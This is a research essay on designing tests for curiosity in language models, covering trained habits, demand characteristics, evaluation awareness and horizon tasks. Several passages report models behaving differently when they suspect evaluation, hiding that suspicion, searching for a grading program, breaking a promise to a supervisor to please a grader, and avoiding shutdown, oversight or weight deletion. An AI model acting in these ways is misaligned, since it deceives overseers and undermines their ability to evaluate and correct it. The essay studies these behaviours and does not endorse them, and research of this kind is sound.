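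This experiment differs somewhat from the card test, in that the agents had an unfinished task and had to commit to an answer to stop searching. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decision to stop depended partly on the evidence without prompting, so the habit may be weaker in more capable models. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model pays for information because it has worked out that the information will help.

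### How training can create the habit

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, saw such a habit form. They trained a model to answer questions with a search engine and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Searching often helped and was never penalised, so by the 50th training step the model almost always searched before answering. Later in training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. It kept relying on search even though, over the same kind of training, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7 to 24.3 per cent.

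Zeng and colleagues showed that the reward is at least partly responsible. When they also rewarded models for using tools efficiently, tool calls fell by 66.7 per cent in a smaller model and 60.7 per cent in a larger one, with no loss of accuracy. They also found that models overuse tools because they misjudge what they already know. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 tool calls on questions that it nearly always answered correctly without help. Such misjudgement can't explain why a model would buy a face-down card, because the model doesn't know the card's colour.

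*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts discouraging tool use reduced calls on every kind of task, including hard ones for which the models needed the tools. A prompt that says the card is useless might similarly make the model less inclined to buy anything, without changing how useful it expects the card to be. A fall in the payment rate after such a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model had been paying because it expected the card to be useful.

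A model's behaviour can look like investment even when training gave it no credit for later benefits. In one version of their experiment, Rentschler and Roberts trained the model with an objective that gave no weight to later rounds. It still explored the slot machines, gained information that proved useful later, and did about as well as before. They suggest that it had learned to vary its choices while the best machine was still uncertain.

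### Is the habit a kind of curiosity?

The argument for counting a learned habit as curiosity is that human curiosity may have begun the same way. Kim and colleagues also suggest this origin, and add that information becomes rewarding through a complex process that people can't track. So someone can sincerely say they just want to know, even though they want to because knowing things is usually useful.

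Ajuwon and colleagues give a reason why a creature would benefit from such a desire. A creature often can't work out in advance how a piece of information will be useful, but curiosity leads it to learn anyway, and it can use the knowledge if a need arises. If this is right, curiosity is useful partly because it doesn't depend on calculating what the information is good for, so the absence of that calculation doesn't count against a model being curious.

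This argument shows that curiosity can have a useful origin, but other tendencies can have one too. Someone who flips a light switch during a power cut does so because the switch has usually worked, not because they are curious about it.

Research on starlings raises the same problem. Ajuwon and colleagues describe a model in which a bird's preference for early news comes from a foraging mechanism. In the wild, a bird that learns no food is coming can search elsewhere, so the news is useful. In the laboratory the bird has to wait regardless, but the mechanism still operates. On this account, the bird's choice need not reflect any interest in information. The original model had trouble explaining the behavior of rats, which stop choosing early news when they must give up a lot of food for it.

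Curiosity can be an urge that people act on with little calculation. FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama (2020), in *The seductive lure of curiosity*, distinguish between a considered judgement that some knowledge would be rewarding and an immediate urge to have it. They think past good experiences with information contribute to the judgement, while the urge can draw people towards information they expect to be unpleasant. As evidence, they cite a study in which people were more willing to hear negative information immediately than in the future.

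A better question is whether the model pays in order to get the information. An experimenter could show the model the colour for free and then offer to sell it another look at the same card. A model that pays to learn the colour would have no reason to accept, but one with a habit of accepting offers to look might do so. The experimenter could also offer a cheaper way to learn the colour, such as asking a question. The model should switch if it is seeking the information, but may stick with its usual action if it is following a fixed habit.

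A habit that fails these checks is a confound, because the model would pay whether or not there was anything to learn. If the model looks for cheaper ways to find out the colour and stops paying once it knows, it seems arbitrary to deny that it is curious just because training made it so. Under the stricter definition proposed by Amayuelas and colleagues, though, it would count as curious only if it chose to look because it expected to learn, and kept what it learned.

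### When the experimenter is wrong about the cost

A subject may also choose information because it misunderstands what it must give up. In the card example, a model that wrongly thought that choosing the information would raise its score would appear to sacrifice points for knowledge. Embrey and colleagues tested for a similar mistake in people.

In their first experiment, 99 people made 60 choices between two options labelled "Find Out Now" and "Keep It Secret". Each option had an even chance of winning points after a 20-second delay. Choosing Find Out Now immediately produced a happy or sad face that showed whether a win was coming, while Keep It Secret produced a confused face. Find Out Now gave 40 points on average and Keep It Secret gave 60, but participants had to learn this from experience. A comparison group chose between a square and a triangle with the same rewards but no early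 news.

The odds of choosing the lower-paying option were 1.76 times as high when it came with early news. In a second experiment with 253 people, they were 1.46 times as high. Participants chose the lower-paying option less often as they gained experience, but the effect of the news didn't significantly weaken.

People might have enjoyed the early news so much that they overestimated the points that came with it. If so, they wouldn't have known how many points they were giving up. The researchers therefore asked participants how many points each option gave. In the first experiment, early news made no detectable difference to the estimates. In the second, the researchers asked more often, both during the choices and afterwards. Some comparisons suggested that people overestimated the points from the informative option, but others showed no difference or suggested the opposite.

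So a mistaken belief about the payoffs probably doesn't explain the preference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many participants gave implausible estimates, including amounts they had never seen. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants expected to use the news, which couldn't change their winnings but could have been useful in some other way. Ajuwon and colleagues discuss the possibility that animals use early signals to prepare for food or to save effort when none is coming. Similarly, someone who saw a sad face could have stopped watching the screen for 20 seconds. That seems a small benefit for giving up a third of one's average winnings, but experimenters can easily overlook such uses.

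An experimenter could run a similar check on a language model by asking it, in separate copies of the conversation, what its score would be after each choice and how likely the colour is to matter later. A model that gets the score wrong hasn't knowingly given up any points. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that the colour will matter, it may well be giving up points as an investment. If it sees no chance and gives up points anyway, calculation becomes a less likely explanation, but habit is still plausible. The models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also kept looking after they had called the results useless.

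## The view that the model is guessing what is wanted or acting as a helpful assistant

A model that sees no use for knowing the card's colour might still pay to look because a person is offering. Chat models are trained to respond well to people, and whoever wrote the offer took the trouble to describe the card and set a price. The model may recognise a test, work out what the experimenter hopes to find and supply it. Or it may look without guessing anything about the study, because a diligent assistant takes up what people offer or because training gave it a curious character.

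The explanation that the model is guessing what is wanted and the explanation that it is acting as a helpful assistant need different controls, because only the first depends on what the model believes about the experiment. They are easy to confuse because both can be described as a wish to please.

### The good subject

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) developed the explanation that human subjects guess what is wanted. He argued that people treat an experiment partly as a problem to solve. They try to work out its real purpose and then behave in a way that supports the hypothesis. Their clues, called demand characteristics, include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the laboratory and the procedure. For example, if a test is given twice with a treatment in between, any student can tell that the researchers expect a change.

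Orne thought most volunteers do this because they want the study to succeed. They hope it will contribute to science, and afterwards they often ask whether they ruined it. Orne called such a volunteer a "good subject".

Orne's informal trials show how much good subjects will put up with. His team wanted a task so pointless that people would soon refuse to continue. They gave each person about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, and took away the person's watch. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, while the subjects were still working. In another version, subjects read a card with instructions to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They continued for several hours, and later explained that they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar.

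These trials had only three or four people per group, but they are a warning for anyone who measures curiosity by what a subject will give up for information. The subjects spent hours on addition for nothing, which doesn't show that they loved it. People will put up with things in an experiment that they wouldn't put up with elsewhere, simply because it is an experiment.

A more careful study by Orne and Scheibe tested whether the trappings of an experiment could produce its results. Subjects spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. Some had a red panic button and believed they were in a study of sensory deprivation. The researchers told another ten they were only a control group and gave them no button. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, but only six of the differences passed a lenient test of statistical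 significance.

Orne thought that good subjects did much of their role-playing without being aware of it, and that they usually weren't pretending. Orne also suspected that clues influence subjects most when they convey the experiment's purpose without making it obvious. Subjects who fully realize what the experimenter expects may try so hard to be honest that they bias the result the other way.

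Psychologists later described other roles, which Weber and Cook reviewed in 1972. A faithful subject follows the instructions and sets aside any suspicions about the hypothesis. A negativistic subject tries to spoil the result. An apprehensive subject mainly wants to make a good impression.

These roles lead to different choices in the card example. A good subject who thinks the study is about curiosity buys the card. A faithful subject told to maximise points doesn't buy it. A negativistic subject does whatever the experimenter doesn't want, and an apprehensive one might buy the card to seem inquisitive or decline it to seem sensible. Declining the card can therefore be as much a social response as buying it.

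### What the offer gives away

The card offer looks like an experiment to a reader of psychology papers. The points can't be spent on anything else, and there are only two neatly defined options. The strongest clue is the statement that the colour cannot affect the score. Someone trying to sell the card would leave that out, and someone who just wanted to share the colour would show it for free. Someone who asks for points and also insists that the colour is useless is most likely a researcher who wants to rule out usefulness as a motive.

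To stop a model from paying because it expects to use the information, the experimenter has to tell it that the information is useless. But the more firmly the experimenter says this, the more obvious the purpose of the experiment becomes.

A model must also guess which result the experimenter wants. If it was trained on the study by Bennett and colleagues, it may remember that people paid and that the researchers treated this as the interesting finding. But the same offer could also test whether a model wastes resources or follows instructions, and then the right answer would be to decline. The bidding agents in *SCARCE* similarly concluded that graders didn't want them to ask for time they couldn't use. The good-subject explanation therefore predicts payment only if the model decides that the test is about curiosity.

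A well-informed good subject could also pass some of the checks that a careless buyer would fail. A model that understands the purpose of the blank-card check would decline the blank card, because buying it would weaken the evidence for curiosity. It could also pay more readily for a card from an evenly mixed deck than for one from a mostly red deck, and so satisfy Wang and Hayden's third criterion without being curious about the card's colour.

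It is harder for a model to guess what the experimenter wants when each offer comes in a fresh conversation. A model that sees only the mostly red deck has to imagine the even deck that the experimenter will compare it with. A model that knows the literature might be able to do this, but it would need much more guesswork than if it saw the two offers side by side.

### Do models notice tests?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in 2026. In 96 per cent of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

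A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and the figure comes from a single safety test rather than a card game. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a current model takes such an odd offer at face value.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of the word "test" from its replies is weak evidence that it didn't recognise one. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 per cent of the time and disclosed this in 11 per cent of interactions.

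Training can make a model think about tests more often, even if nobody intends this. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI compared an earlier and a later version of o3 from a training run without safety training. The share of runs in which the model reasoned explicitly about evaluation rose from 2.0 per cent in the earlier version to 20.6 per cent in the later one. The later version speculated about what the scoring might reward, tried to recall similar tests and searched for the file containing the grading program.

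Apollo and OpenAI were studying scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Demand characteristics offer a simpler explanation of the model's behavior. Its training text included material about AI evaluations. It tended to score better when it correctly guessed what a grader was looking for, so training strengthened the guessing. The model didn't need a hidden goal, or even a desire for high scores, just as Orne's subjects didn't need to be trying to sabotage the research.

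This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from the alternatives, since looking for the grading program could also be a step in a plan to cheat. Some of the published examples may also be weaker than they seem. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* gives a sceptical reading of such transcripts, including the later o3 version's answer to a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset. That dataset tests what models know about their own circumstances, so a model that thinks about testing while answering may just be staying on topic.

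OpenAI found the increase in tests of ability and in games as well as in safety tests. It calls this kind of reasoning metagaming, which means thinking about feedback or oversight outside the story of the scenario. A model that reasoned this way about the card would be thinking about who wrote the game and why.

### Do they act on what they guess?

Noticing a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. The test measured whether a model respects warnings it encounters during a task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, compared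 with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases. But it also reports that they respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The difference seems to depend on what the models thought was being tested. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was whether they respected warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was whether they resisted malicious instructions planted in their material. The wrong guess would make a genuine warning look like a trick to ignore.

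These percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour, because a more careful model might both guess better and heed more warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling them only that an evaluation was under way made no significant difference to the success rate, but telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one changed it substantially, in opposite directions.

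For a card test, this means that the model's guess about the purpose matters more than whether it suspects a test, and that demand characteristics can hide curiosity as well as imitate it. A model that would otherwise spend points to see the card might keep them because it has mistaken the offer for a test of thrift, so a low rate of spending is no safer from this problem than a high one.

A distorted test can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to behave better in real use. Similarly, payment rates might rank several models by curiosity in roughly the right order, even if they are a poor measure of how curious any one model is. That would require the models to make fairly similar guesses about the experiment, but newer models are better at spotting artificial details.

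There is stronger evidence that a model's beliefs about what others want can change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a late version of o3 on invented documents. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing tasks and a company leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then did coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copy trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the other copy. For an earlier version of o3, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

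This is close to what Orne described, except that the model was following a grader rather than a researcher. Training pushes a model much more strongly to satisfy graders than researchers. A model might reason the same way about an experimenter's hopes, but it might also ignore them if no score seems to be attached.

Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise it as a test. They give a few selected examples of this. In one, the model took the stated preference for a trap and sided with the company's leadership instead, much like Orne's subjects who overcorrected against what the experimenter seemed to want. Selected transcripts can't show how common this behaviour is.

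*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses some evidence from inside a Claude model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated behavioural audits. In 43 per cent of transcripts, a judge found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32 and 36 per cent. But cheema finds the wording of the results confusing, and complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction would matter most in interpreting a card test.

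### Making a good impression on a personality test

An older experiment found that models can change their answers once they recognise what a psychologist is measuring. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave several models a standard personality questionnaire with 100 items. They varied how many items each model saw at once and started a new conversation for each batch. The purpose was obvious when a model saw 20 items together, but a single item gave it little evidence that it was taking a personality test.

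As the batches grew, GPT-4's self-ratings rose for extraversion, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness to experience, and fell for neuroticism. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, which is very large. Openness, the trait on the questionnaire closest to curiosity, rose from 3.31 to 4.09 on a five-point scale.

Salecha and colleagues tested whether recognising the survey caused the shift. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random items with over 90 per cent accuracy. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five items together, even when it answered only a single question. Rewording the items and changing their order made little difference. Reversing the items, so that agreement meant less of a trait, roughly halved the shift. A tendency to agree with everything therefore can't fully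 explain it.

This is good evidence that recognising a measurement can change a model's answers, but weaker evidence that models try to confirm hypotheses, because the researchers weren't hoping for agreeable answers. GPT-4 behaved more like an apprehensive subject, who wants to look good, than like a good subject, who wants the study to work. In a card test, either motive could lead a model to spend points on useless information, since curiosity is an attractive trait. But wanting to look good could also lead it to save its points, since wasting them is unattractive.

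Salecha and colleagues suspect that their findings may not extend to measures that are less common in the training text or less tied to social approval. Personality questionnaires are common, but few people have seen a curiosity cost test. A model may therefore find the card offer harder to recognise as a test, although current models are much better at recognising tests than the ones in the experiment.

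Making the options equally flattering can reduce this bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a questionnaire that does this. Raters score the desirability of each trait on a nine-point scale, and the questionnaire pairs statements about different traits whose scores are as close as possible, so the model can't make a good impression just by choosing the nicer one. Similarly, the options in a card test could be worded so that declining sounds as appealing as looking. For example, "keep your points for the final total" makes declining sound sensible, which is about as appealing as the inquisitive "see the card", whereas "refuse to look" makes it sound sullen.

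### The assistant that guesses nothing

The second explanation doesn't require the model to reason this way. When people mention a file, link or tool to a chat model, they usually want the model to use it, and an assistant that ignores an attached document seems lazy. A model trained to help these people might treat "you can pay 2 points to see the card" as an invitation and accept it without considering who is asking or why.

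This differs from the learned habit of looking. A model learns to accept offers because people tend to prefer an assistant that engages with what they bring up. That preference isn't specific to information, so the habit should extend to other offers. For instance, a model might also give up 2 points to have a border drawn around its final score.

If the points seem to belong to the user, a model trying to be helpful may save them, as a good employee wouldn't spend company money on a magazine. Helpfulness is most plausible as an explanation for paying when the points are clearly the model's own and the user seems to be encouraging it to look.

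The model might also look because it has learned to be a curious character, which some developers want. Anthropic's 2024 post *Claude's Character* lists curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness among the traits the company tries to give its models. In the method it describes, Claude writes messages relevant to a chosen trait, produces several replies in keeping with its intended character, and ranks them by how well they fit. Anthropic then uses the rankings for further training. The constitution Anthropic later published for Claude, which sets out the values and character the company hopes the model will have, also includes curiosity.

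A model with this training could spend points on the card because its character is to respond that way when something is hidden, without any idea that a researcher is studying curiosity. This could happen even if the training never involved cards or points, as long as the character is general enough to extend to them. It is uncertain whether it is, because curious conversation is much easier to train and reward than a willingness to give something up for knowledge.

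The personality results fit this explanation too. In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Salecha's co-author Johannes Eichstaedt suggested that the questionnaire activates patterns from the models' training text that human feedback has reinforced. Nobody trained the models to answer personality surveys. On this view, a series of questions about character brings out the agreeable, open-minded assistant, and the model describes itself accordingly. It need not have inferred what the psychologists wanted.

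### Does a trained character count?

A serious objection to treating the curious character as an alternative to curiosity is that behaviour that comes from training can still be curiosity, as with the learned habit of looking. Many human traits begin as roles. A new nurse, for example, may act calm for months before becoming calm. If a model acts curiously everywhere, even when it has to give something up to do so, it seems to have the trait.

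The comparison with an actor doesn't fully answer this. An actor who plays a curious detective may have no interest in anybody's secrets offstage, and we can compare the role with the rest of the actor's life. With a chat model, it is far from clear that there is anyone behind the character with different tastes, so if we call its behaviour a performance, there may be nothing to contrast it with.

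A better reply is to look closely at what the model does consistently. Training on a character's replies mostly rewards talk. A model can ask eager questions in every conversation and still give up nothing to learn the answers, just as some people ask about a colleague's holiday only to be friendly. Its talk would be consistent, but the trait would be closer to friendliness than to curiosity. Requiring the model to give something up for the answers tests whether the character's interest extends beyond what it says.

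The objection also doesn't show that an obliging assistant is curious. A model that buys a card whenever someone suggests it has a consistent trait, but that trait is compliance rather than curiosity.

The objection seems largely right for the curious character. If the model pays for information but not for blank cards or decorative borders, and does so across different settings and roles, it is reasonable to call it curious. If it stops paying when the prompt gives it another job, we have learned that it can play a curious character, which is much less interesting to anyone who wants to know what it values.

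The good subject may not be faking. In people, demand characteristics can produce genuine experiences as well as false reports, so someone who realises that a study is about curiosity might become curious about the card. But a desire that appears only when the subject has guessed the hypothesis is weak evidence of what the subject wants outside the laboratory.

### Where the two explanations differ

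If the good-subject explanation is right, the model pays because of what it believes about the study, so changing that belief without changing the offer should change how often it pays. The assistant explanation predicts little change, as long as the new wording doesn't also alter the model's role or suggest that the user wants the points saved.

| Change to the card test | Prediction if the model is guessing what is wanted | Prediction if it is acting as an assistant |
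|---|---|---|
| The model comes to believe that the study is about thrift | It pays less often | Little change |
| The same offer comes up in ordinary work, with no sign of a study | It pays less often | It pays about as often, or more |
| The prompt states the hypothesis outright | It pays more often, or less if it leans over backwards | Little change |
| The card is blank | It declines, if it sees why the blank card is there | An obliging assistant pays and a curious character declines |

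Anthropic's constitution gives another reason to expect a difference. Under the constitution, according to cheema, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this perfectly, the good-subject explanation could not account for Claude buying the card, but the assistant explanation still could, because a model that is equally obliging everywhere would buy the card everywhere.

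The two explanations can overlap. A helpful assistant that realises it is talking to a researcher may decide that providing the expected result is the most helpful thing to do. Its motive would come from the assistant role, but its behaviour would depend on its guess about what the researcher expects, so it should behave as the good-subject explanation predicts.

Orne proposed a way to find out what subjects are likely to guess about an experiment's purpose. The experimenter describes the whole procedure to people who never take part, then asks them what they think the hypothesis is and how they would have behaved. Outsiders are used because real subjects may invent a hypothesis to explain what they have just done. If the outsiders' predictions match the real subjects' behaviour, demand characteristics become a plausible explanation, although Orne stresses that this is not proof.

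The method suits language models unusually well because an experimenter can put the questions to the same model in a separate conversation, whereas with people the outsiders have to be different individuals from the same population. If the model answers that the experimenter expects a refusal, yet pays when it gets the real offer, that is evidence against the good-subject explanation. If it answers that the experimenter expects payment, the result is harder to interpret, because the question itself reveals that there is an experiment and can prompt the model to produce a hypothesis that played no part in its decision to buy the card.

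## Does the model stop paying when the information cannot be used?

If a model buys the card because it expects to use the colour, it should stop buying when it cannot use the colour. A curious model may also pay less then, because the colour matters less, but it should still pay something. An experimenter can therefore make the information less useful step by step and see whether the payment rate falls to zero.

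Psychologists make a similar comparison with people by changing the horizon, which is the number of remaining choices in which a person could use the information. Researchers have since given the same task to language models. So far, their results are more useful for designing a card test than for judging whether models are curious.

### The Horizon Task

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the standard version. Participants play a series of short games, each with two slot machines. Each machine's payouts vary around an average that participants don't know and that stays fixed for the whole game. According to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, the payouts have a standard deviation of 8 points, so a single play gives only a rough estimate of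 a machine's average.

Each game has two stages:

1. For the first four plays, the experimenter tells the participant which machine to use. In some games the participant sees three results from one machine and one from the other. In the rest, they see two from each.
2. The participant then makes either one free choice or six.

The researchers mainly compare the first free choice in short and long games, because up to that point the participant has seen the same amount of evidence in both.

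Suppose the left machine has given 52, 48 and 50 points, and the right machine gave 46 on its only play. Based on these results, choosing the right machine means giving up about 4 points. This could be sensible with six choices left, because if the right machine gives 60, the participant can play it five more times. With one choice left, the participant can't use the result, because the game is then over and the next game has different machines.

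We can write this as a formula. If $n$ free choices remain, the value of playing machine $m$ is

$$Q_n(m)=\mathbb{E}[r_m]+\mathbb{E}[V_{n-1}\mid m],\qquad V_0=0.$$

Here $r_m$ is the payout from this play, and $V_{n-1}$ is the most the participant can expect to earn from the remaining choices, given what this play reveals. When $n$ is 1, the second term is zero, so only the payout counts.

The task is an imperfect test of curiosity because the machine that provides the information also gives points. Someone who picks the less-known machine for their only choice may be curious about it, or may just enjoy a gamble. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* describes the usual solution, which is to treat the one-choice games as a baseline to account for some people liking ambiguity and others avoiding it. Similarly, *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in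 directed, but not random* defines directed exploration as the change in information seeking between the two horizons.

This makes sense for researchers who want to study exploration with a purpose. But any curiosity that persists when the information is useless is part of the baseline, so their measure removes it. A card test would need to keep the baseline, which is safer there than in the Horizon Task because the card earns no points, so a gambler has no reason to buy it.

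Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, combined data from 1,392 participants and found that people sought information more, and chose more erratically, when they had six choices left than when they had one. A standard statistical model correctly predicted 80.7 per cent of choices in the one-choice games but 73.2 per cent in the six-choice games. More flexible neural networks didn't close the gap.

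This matters for a card test because random choices can be mistaken for deliberate purchases. If a model rarely buys the card but chooses more randomly when the stakes are higher, it will pay more often even if it never decides that the colour is worth the price.

Luo and colleagues also found that people became more predictable over the course of a six-choice game. But their last choice was still harder to predict than the single choice in a short game, although in both cases there was no later choice to use the information in. The comparison isn't exact, because players had seen more results by the end of the longer game. Still, it may mean that some exploring continues after it has stopped being useful.

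### When people can learn without choosing

Nussenbaum and Daw (2024), in *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, tried a different way to make exploration pointless. They asked 163 young adults to pick the tree with the larger apples in 160 short games. Participants first saw three apples from one tree and one from the other. One or four monkeys then appeared on the screen, one for each remaining free choice.

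In half of the blocks, participants saw only the apples they picked. In the other half, they also saw the apple they would have got from the other tree. They didn't need to choose a tree to learn about it in those blocks, so the number of remaining choices should no longer have affected which tree they chose.

Participants still chose the less-known tree more often in the longer games, even when they could see both apples, and the effect of the horizon wasn't significantly smaller than in the ordinary blocks.

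Nussenbaum and Daw suggest three reasons. Participants may have taken more risks when they had more chances left. They may have followed a rule of thumb, such as exploring whenever a game is long. Or they may have allowed for their tendency to learn less from apples they didn't pick. On average, those apples influenced their later choices 77 per cent as much as the apples they did pick. In support of this last explanation, the participants who learned most from the unpicked apples also showed the largest difference in information seeking between the two kinds of block.

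Curiosity about the apples is a poor explanation, because participants were going to see both anyway. An experimenter could use the same design in a card test by telling the model that it will see the card at the same moment whether or not it gives up 2 points. If it still gives them up, it isn't doing so to find out the colour.

### What language models have done

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, turned the Horizon Task into text. The prompt listed four past payouts from two casino machines and told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to win as much as possible over one or six more rounds. GPT-3 did well, with choices that fell an average of 2.72 points short of the better machine, compared with 3.24 for people.

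But the number of rounds had no detectable effect on how often GPT-3 tried the less-known machine. It strongly preferred the machine it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz think this is partly because a model trained to predict text learns that a recent phrase is likely to appear again.

GPT-3 seems to have ignored the horizon altogether. It didn't look in the one-choice games, but it also failed to look in the six-choice games, where looking was useful. Its behavior in the one-choice games therefore doesn't show that it wasn't curious.

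Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave the task to 35 models in *CogBench* and highlighted seven well-known ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 1. Almost all of these seven earned more than people did, but by sticking with the machine that looked better rather than exploring as people do. The main exception was a chat version of LLaMA 2, which chose more randomly than people.

These results depend partly on the prompt. The original wording made GPT-3 name a machine immediately, without reasoning first. Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023), in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, tried other wordings and levels of randomness on three OpenAI models. With simple changes to the prompt, the models started with worse choices and improved over the six rounds, much as people do. But they measured how many points the models lost in each round, not whether the first choice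 changed with the horizon. A model can improve over six rounds just by collecting more results, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that the models took the horizon into account.

Training on human choices hasn't solved the problem either. Centaur was trained on data from psychology experiments, including human data from this task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found that Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a specialised model did, but failed to reproduce the effect of the horizon when it played whole games by itself. A model can therefore learn what people tend to do in an experiment without doing the same when it takes part.

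Newer models explore more if they reason first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on a game with two machines and ten rounds. Reasoning raised their tendency to try uncertain options to about the human level. The models fell short of people in a harder game with four machines whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds. The researchers kept the length of each game fixed, so they didn't test whether the models would stop exploring once exploring became useless.

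There is also evidence of the opposite habit, repeating the previous choice. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports on games in which two options were equally good. Under strict settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after a loss only about 3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 9 per cent. A model that repeats its choices this often might leave a card face down simply because it left the last one face down.

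No published study seems to have run the full comparison between one choice and six on the leading models of 2026. These models are much more capable than GPT-3 and may well take account of the number of rounds. Until someone tests this, a card test should include offers in which the colour is clearly useful. If a model buys the card equally often whether the colour is worth 30 points or nothing, then usefulness doesn't affect its decision, though the experimenter still won't know why it buys the card.

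### Telling the model that the game is over

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) came closest to testing current models in this way. They asked whether models avoid threats for their own sake or only to protect their ability to earn points later. They adapted the points game that Keeling and colleagues had used to study pain and pleasure, in which picking 3 earns the most points.

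In five versions of the prompt, picking 3 also had an unpleasant consequence:

- less computing power
- restricted capabilities
- a period of shutdown
- a period of human oversight
- a chance that the developer would delete the model's weights.

In the sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the strength of each consequence from 0 to 10 and ran each of the eleven levels 50 times.

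For each model and consequence, they estimated how the probability $P$ of picking 3 depended on the level $x$:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1x.$$

A negative slope $\beta_1$ means that the model picked 3 less often as the consequence grew stronger. The switching point, $-\beta_0/\beta_1$, is the level at which the model was as likely to pick 3 as not. The slope was statistically significant in 23 of the 48 combinations, but the researchers judged only five to be coherent trade-offs.

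They then added a sentence to every prompt saying that this was the final round. If a model had been avoiding shutdown only to keep earning points, the threat of shutdown should now have affected it much less. This time they ran each level only 10 times. They could test only six of the models, because Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were no longer available.

| Model and consequence | Slope, original prompt | Slope, final round | Switching point, original prompt | Switching point, final round |
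|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, restricted capabilities | −0.20 | −0.16 | 15.97 | 20.10 |
| GPT-5, deletion | −0.37 | −0.23 | 4.14 | 7.76 |
| GPT-4o, less computing power | −1.79 | −1.08 | 2.27 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4o, oversight | −0.57 | −0.37 | 7.34 | 3.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deletion | −1.72 | −1.98 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, oversight | −0.42 | −0.58 | 8.45 | 8.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shutdown | −1.17 | −0.83 | 2.99 | 0.87 |

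GPT-5's slope for restricted capabilities barely changed in the final round, but it stopped being significant, and *Beyond Mimicry* presents this as the clearest sign of a model protecting its future points. The final round has a fifth of the data, which makes the standard error about $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times as large. The original slope was about 4.3 standard errors from zero. If GPT-5's behaviour had not changed, the slope in the smaller sample would be expected to be about 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and would have lost its significance about half the time. The actual change of 0.04 is only about a third of its own standard error, so it is no evidence that GPT-5 responded less to restricted capabilities in the final round.

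GPT-5's response to deletion remained significant in the final round, as *Beyond Mimicry* emphasises, but it appears to have weakened. The fitted curves imply that when deletion was certain, GPT-5 picked 3 about 10 per cent of the time with the original prompt and 37 per cent of the time in the final round. We'd expect this if the model was choosing in order to go on earning points. The difference between the slopes falls a little short of significance, so confirming it would take a larger sample.

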